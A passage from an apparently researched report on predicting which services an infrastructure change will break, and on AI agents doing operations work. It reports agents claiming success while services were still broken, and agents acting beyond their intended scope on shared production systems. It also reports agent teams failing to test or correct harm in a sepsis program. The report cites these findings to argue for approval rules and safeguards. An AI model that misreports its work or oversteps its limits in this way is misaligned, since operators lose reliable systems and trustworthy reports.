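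A simpler method is to ask a language model directly whether a change could cause an outage. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), a model trained on past changes answers 0 or 1, and the relative likelihood of the two answers becomes a risk score. The company chooses the score at which to warn the author, require another review or block the change. At Prime Video, language models asked for a verdict missed patterns that the two-step system caught.

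These scores estimate whether a change is dangerous but don't identify what it will break. They also depend on the written description of the change, which influenced the predictions in *Learning from Change* more than anything else. Someone describing a change won't mention a dependency they don't know about, so the description is least informative when a change fails through an unseen dependency. A model can partly make up for this by learning that certain kinds of change often go wrong.

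### Following the dependency graph

To predict which services a change will harm, an agent can query a dependency graph. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) sets out such a method for repairs that a language model proposes:

1. Find every service within a set number of steps of the one the action targets.
2. Estimate the probability that the action will harm each of them.
3. Multiply each probability by the service's traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add up the results.
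4. Label the total low, medium or high by comparing it with scores from 50 past incidents.
5. Simulate the action in a digital twin, a working model of the system.
6. Carry out the action automatically if confidence in the rollback is high enough, and otherwise send it to a person.

Step 3 gives the blast radius of an action *a* as

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a),

where w(s) is the traffic of service *s* and p(s | a) is the probability that the action harms it.

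Suppose the bookshop's graph records that Reviews sends requests to Search and that Checkout shares its server. The Search engineer asks about the larger cache:

| Service | Traffic, w | Estimated probability of harm, p | w × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Checkout | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Shipping | 0.1 | Not in the query result | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.17 |

The query finds Checkout, which the engineer had overlooked. It misses Shipping because Shipping never calls Search and only reads a file that an hourly job builds. Someone could add that file to the graph, but they would first have to discover that it matters.

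Even a complete graph isn't always enough to predict whether a change will break a service. Imagine a second bookshop with the same graph, but whose programmer let Shipping read two digits. A cache size of 10 breaks Shipping in the first shop but not in the second. A method that uses only the graph and the change gives the same answer for both shops, so it must be wrong about one of them.

Traffic is also a poor measure of importance. The login service for a company's engineers receives few requests, so its loss would hardly raise the total. But in 2019, Cloudflare's engineers could not send a repair command because their login had failed. Step 6 is weak because it relies on a judgement about rollback. At Azure Front Door in 2025, the copy saved for rollback contained the fault.

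### Learning from changes that broke something

In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the results of real changes to predict breakage. They repeatedly restored a system to the same state, made a different change each time and recorded which components broke. The trained model then predicted the effects of new changes on systems it had not seen. Every change passed the tests of the component it altered, so any harm could be detected only in other components.

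They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted failures that happen) with recall (the share of actual failures predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the bookshop, a graph query predicts that Reviews and Checkout will fail, but the services that fail are Checkout and Shipping. Precision is one half because one of the two predictions is correct, and recall is one half because the query finds one of the two failures, so F1 is 0.5. Su and colleagues report separate scores for failures that spread through connections missing from the graph. These connections are close to what this report calls hidden dependencies.

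| Failures to predict | F1 from the graph alone | F1 from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All, in simulated systems | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| Through missing connections, in simulated systems | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| Through missing connections, in real software libraries | 0.137 | 0.198 |

The last row comes closest to directly measuring how well a model foresees hidden dependencies. Training helped, but the model scored 0.198. With equal precision and recall, that means it finds about one in five of these failures, and about four in five of its warnings are false. Its language model had only 3 billion parameters, so today's leading models might do considerably better. The graph was still better at predicting failures that travel along recorded connections, which is a good reason to use both the graph and the model.

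An uncertain prediction can still be useful. Suppose an agent asks the trained model for 20 predictions about the cache change and Shipping fails in 6 of them, which gives a probability β of 0.3. Updating Shipping in advance costs 1 unit, and leaving it to break costs 5. Su and colleagues show that the update is worthwhile if

β > cost of updating / cost of breakage = 1/5 = 0.2.

The agent should therefore update Shipping, although the update will probably prove unnecessary. It could also test Shipping first and update it only if the test fails. The expected cost is then the cost of the test plus 0.3 × 1, which is lower than the cost of updating straight away if the test costs less than 0.7. When the cost of tests was low enough, testing every component worked better than planning from the learned predictions.

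### Which outages each method could have caught

The table compares four ways of checking a change. Its entries about the outages are inferences from the companies' accounts, since nobody has run these methods on the original systems.

| Method | Outage it could have prevented or shortened | Outage it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A dry run, which lists the planned changes without making them | Cloudflare, February 2026 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
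| A query of the dependency graph | S3, February 2017 | Google Cloud, June 2025 |
| A trial on a copy of the system | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | DynamoDB, October 2025 |
| Automatic reversal when harm appears | Cloudflare, December 2025 | Azure Front Door, October 2025 |

A dry run would have exposed the problem at Cloudflare by listing thousands of live prefixes for deletion, but at CrowdStrike it would have correctly listed one new data file without revealing the fault. At Google, a dependency graph would have shown that many services depend on Service Control, but it would have shown the same for every policy change and could not have distinguished a complete policy from one with blank fields. The race condition in DynamoDB depended on such rare timing that a trial would almost certainly not have triggered it.

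### How agents differ from engineers

An agent with broad permissions can read far more code than an engineer has time for, including other teams' code, but it may not recognise why a particular file matters. In SREGym, agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before first attempting a repair, but they tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause and disregarded it.

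Direct comparisons of AI agents with people are rare. Fu and colleagues cite one from 2026, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent. The gap is much wider than scores on other benchmarks would suggest, but the comparison covers only one kind of database.

Part of the gap may come from knowledge that staff never wrote down. At the university computing centre, operators considered an incident closed only after someone had cleared a marker. InfraBench scored that step, and agents completed it in 1 of 54 attempts. An experienced colleague would have known the custom or whom to ask.

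Agents often guess when their instructions leave out information they need. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 routine tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, each worded 32 ways. When the wording identified the target precisely, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When several objects fitted the description, the figure fell to 8.6 per cent.

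Ji and colleagues also set the task on a contained system in half the wordings and on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo, in the other half. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of the runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent of those on shared ones, whereas a careful engineer would presumably hesitate more before touching a production system. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can be warned of wide effects and still act, though the models were mostly small and the result may not hold for the leading ones.

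Agents also tend to accept a passed check as proof of safety. In 756 failed attempts in Incident-Arena, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits. In the identity task at the computing centre, some agents stopped when a status display showed "approved", although the outdated key behind it was still in place. Engineers make this mistake too, and in 2025 Azure Front Door's protection system, which was ordinary software, also treated a passed check as proof of safety.

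An agent can act so quickly that it finishes a change before a delayed fault appears, as happened with the rollout at Azure Front Door. This concern about agents rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The remedy is to enforce a wait during which the agent changes nothing. Giving the agent more time may not help, because in Incident-Arena the agents that took longer to finish after their last correct action usually did worse.

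Copies of one agent can also repeat the same mistake. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of fault one time in ten, two independent reviewers will both miss it one time in a hundred. But if two agents use the same model and miss the fault for the same reason, both will miss it close to one time in ten. Using different models may help less than hoped. The 18 configurations in InfraBench used models from nine companies, yet all 18 left clean-up work undone and 15 overlooked settings hidden in a configuration database.

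### Weaker checking in teams of agents

Large changes may involve several agents, each responsible for one part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance the cost of treatment against missed cases.

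With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's did. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed patients. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to correct it. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from work that no agent took responsibility for.

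This resembles the outages in which every part worked as its own team intended. The evidence is indirect because none of the tasks involved infrastructure. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. For an infrastructure change, that agent could run tests that cross team boundaries, such as counting the rows in Cloudflare's feature file after the database permissions change.

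### Agents that need the system they repair

Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025, affected OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run many agents. A Cloudflare customer who relied on such an agent to redirect its visitors could have lost the agent just when it was needed. For Cloudflare itself, the dependency could form a complete loop:

- To repair the proxy, engineers need the agent.
- The agent needs its model.
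- Requests to the model pass through the proxy.

Whether this loop exists depends on the route the agent's requests take. A model provider's website can fail while the interface agents use keeps working, so each operator has to test its own agent's connection. The agent's login and the network between it and the servers can create similar loops.

Current benchmarks don't test whether an agent foresees that a change will cut it off from its own model. In Incident-Arena, for example, the network rules deliberately keep that connection open. An agent that loses its model halfway through a repair may also leave the system in a state that nobody planned. Partial repairs seldom work, and of 595 attempts in which agents carried out only part of the reference solution, 15 passed.

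Operators can reduce the risk by keeping a second model that does not depend on the same network, or a smaller model that runs on their own machines. They can also use Meta's approach to circular dependencies and rehearse a recovery with the agent switched off. These drills matter more as agents take over routine repairs, because staff will otherwise get less practice. In 2019, Cloudflare engineers hardly knew their emergency login from lack of practice.

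### Which changes should need approval

Amazon and Microsoft both offer operations agents, and customers who use them have to decide which changes a person should approve. Approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but a person who approves nearly everything is unlikely to notice the rare harmful one.

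People might consider agents' requests more carefully if there were fewer of them. Ji and colleagues recommend letting agents work alone on tasks that change one bounded object and requiring a person to be involved in changes to shared control planes, such as those that manage traffic or capacity. Their results support this distinction, since agents exceeded the intended scope in 60 to 77 per cent of runs on shared control planes, compared with 14 to 38 per cent elsewhere.

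An approval rule based on a change's expected effects depends on someone predicting those effects correctly. Cloudflare's engineers had good reason to think that changing a database permission would affect only the database, and that switching off an internal test tool would affect only the tool, so such a rule would have let an agent make either change without human approval. Limits that apply to every change, such as S3's minimum capacity for each subsystem, do not depend on that prediction.
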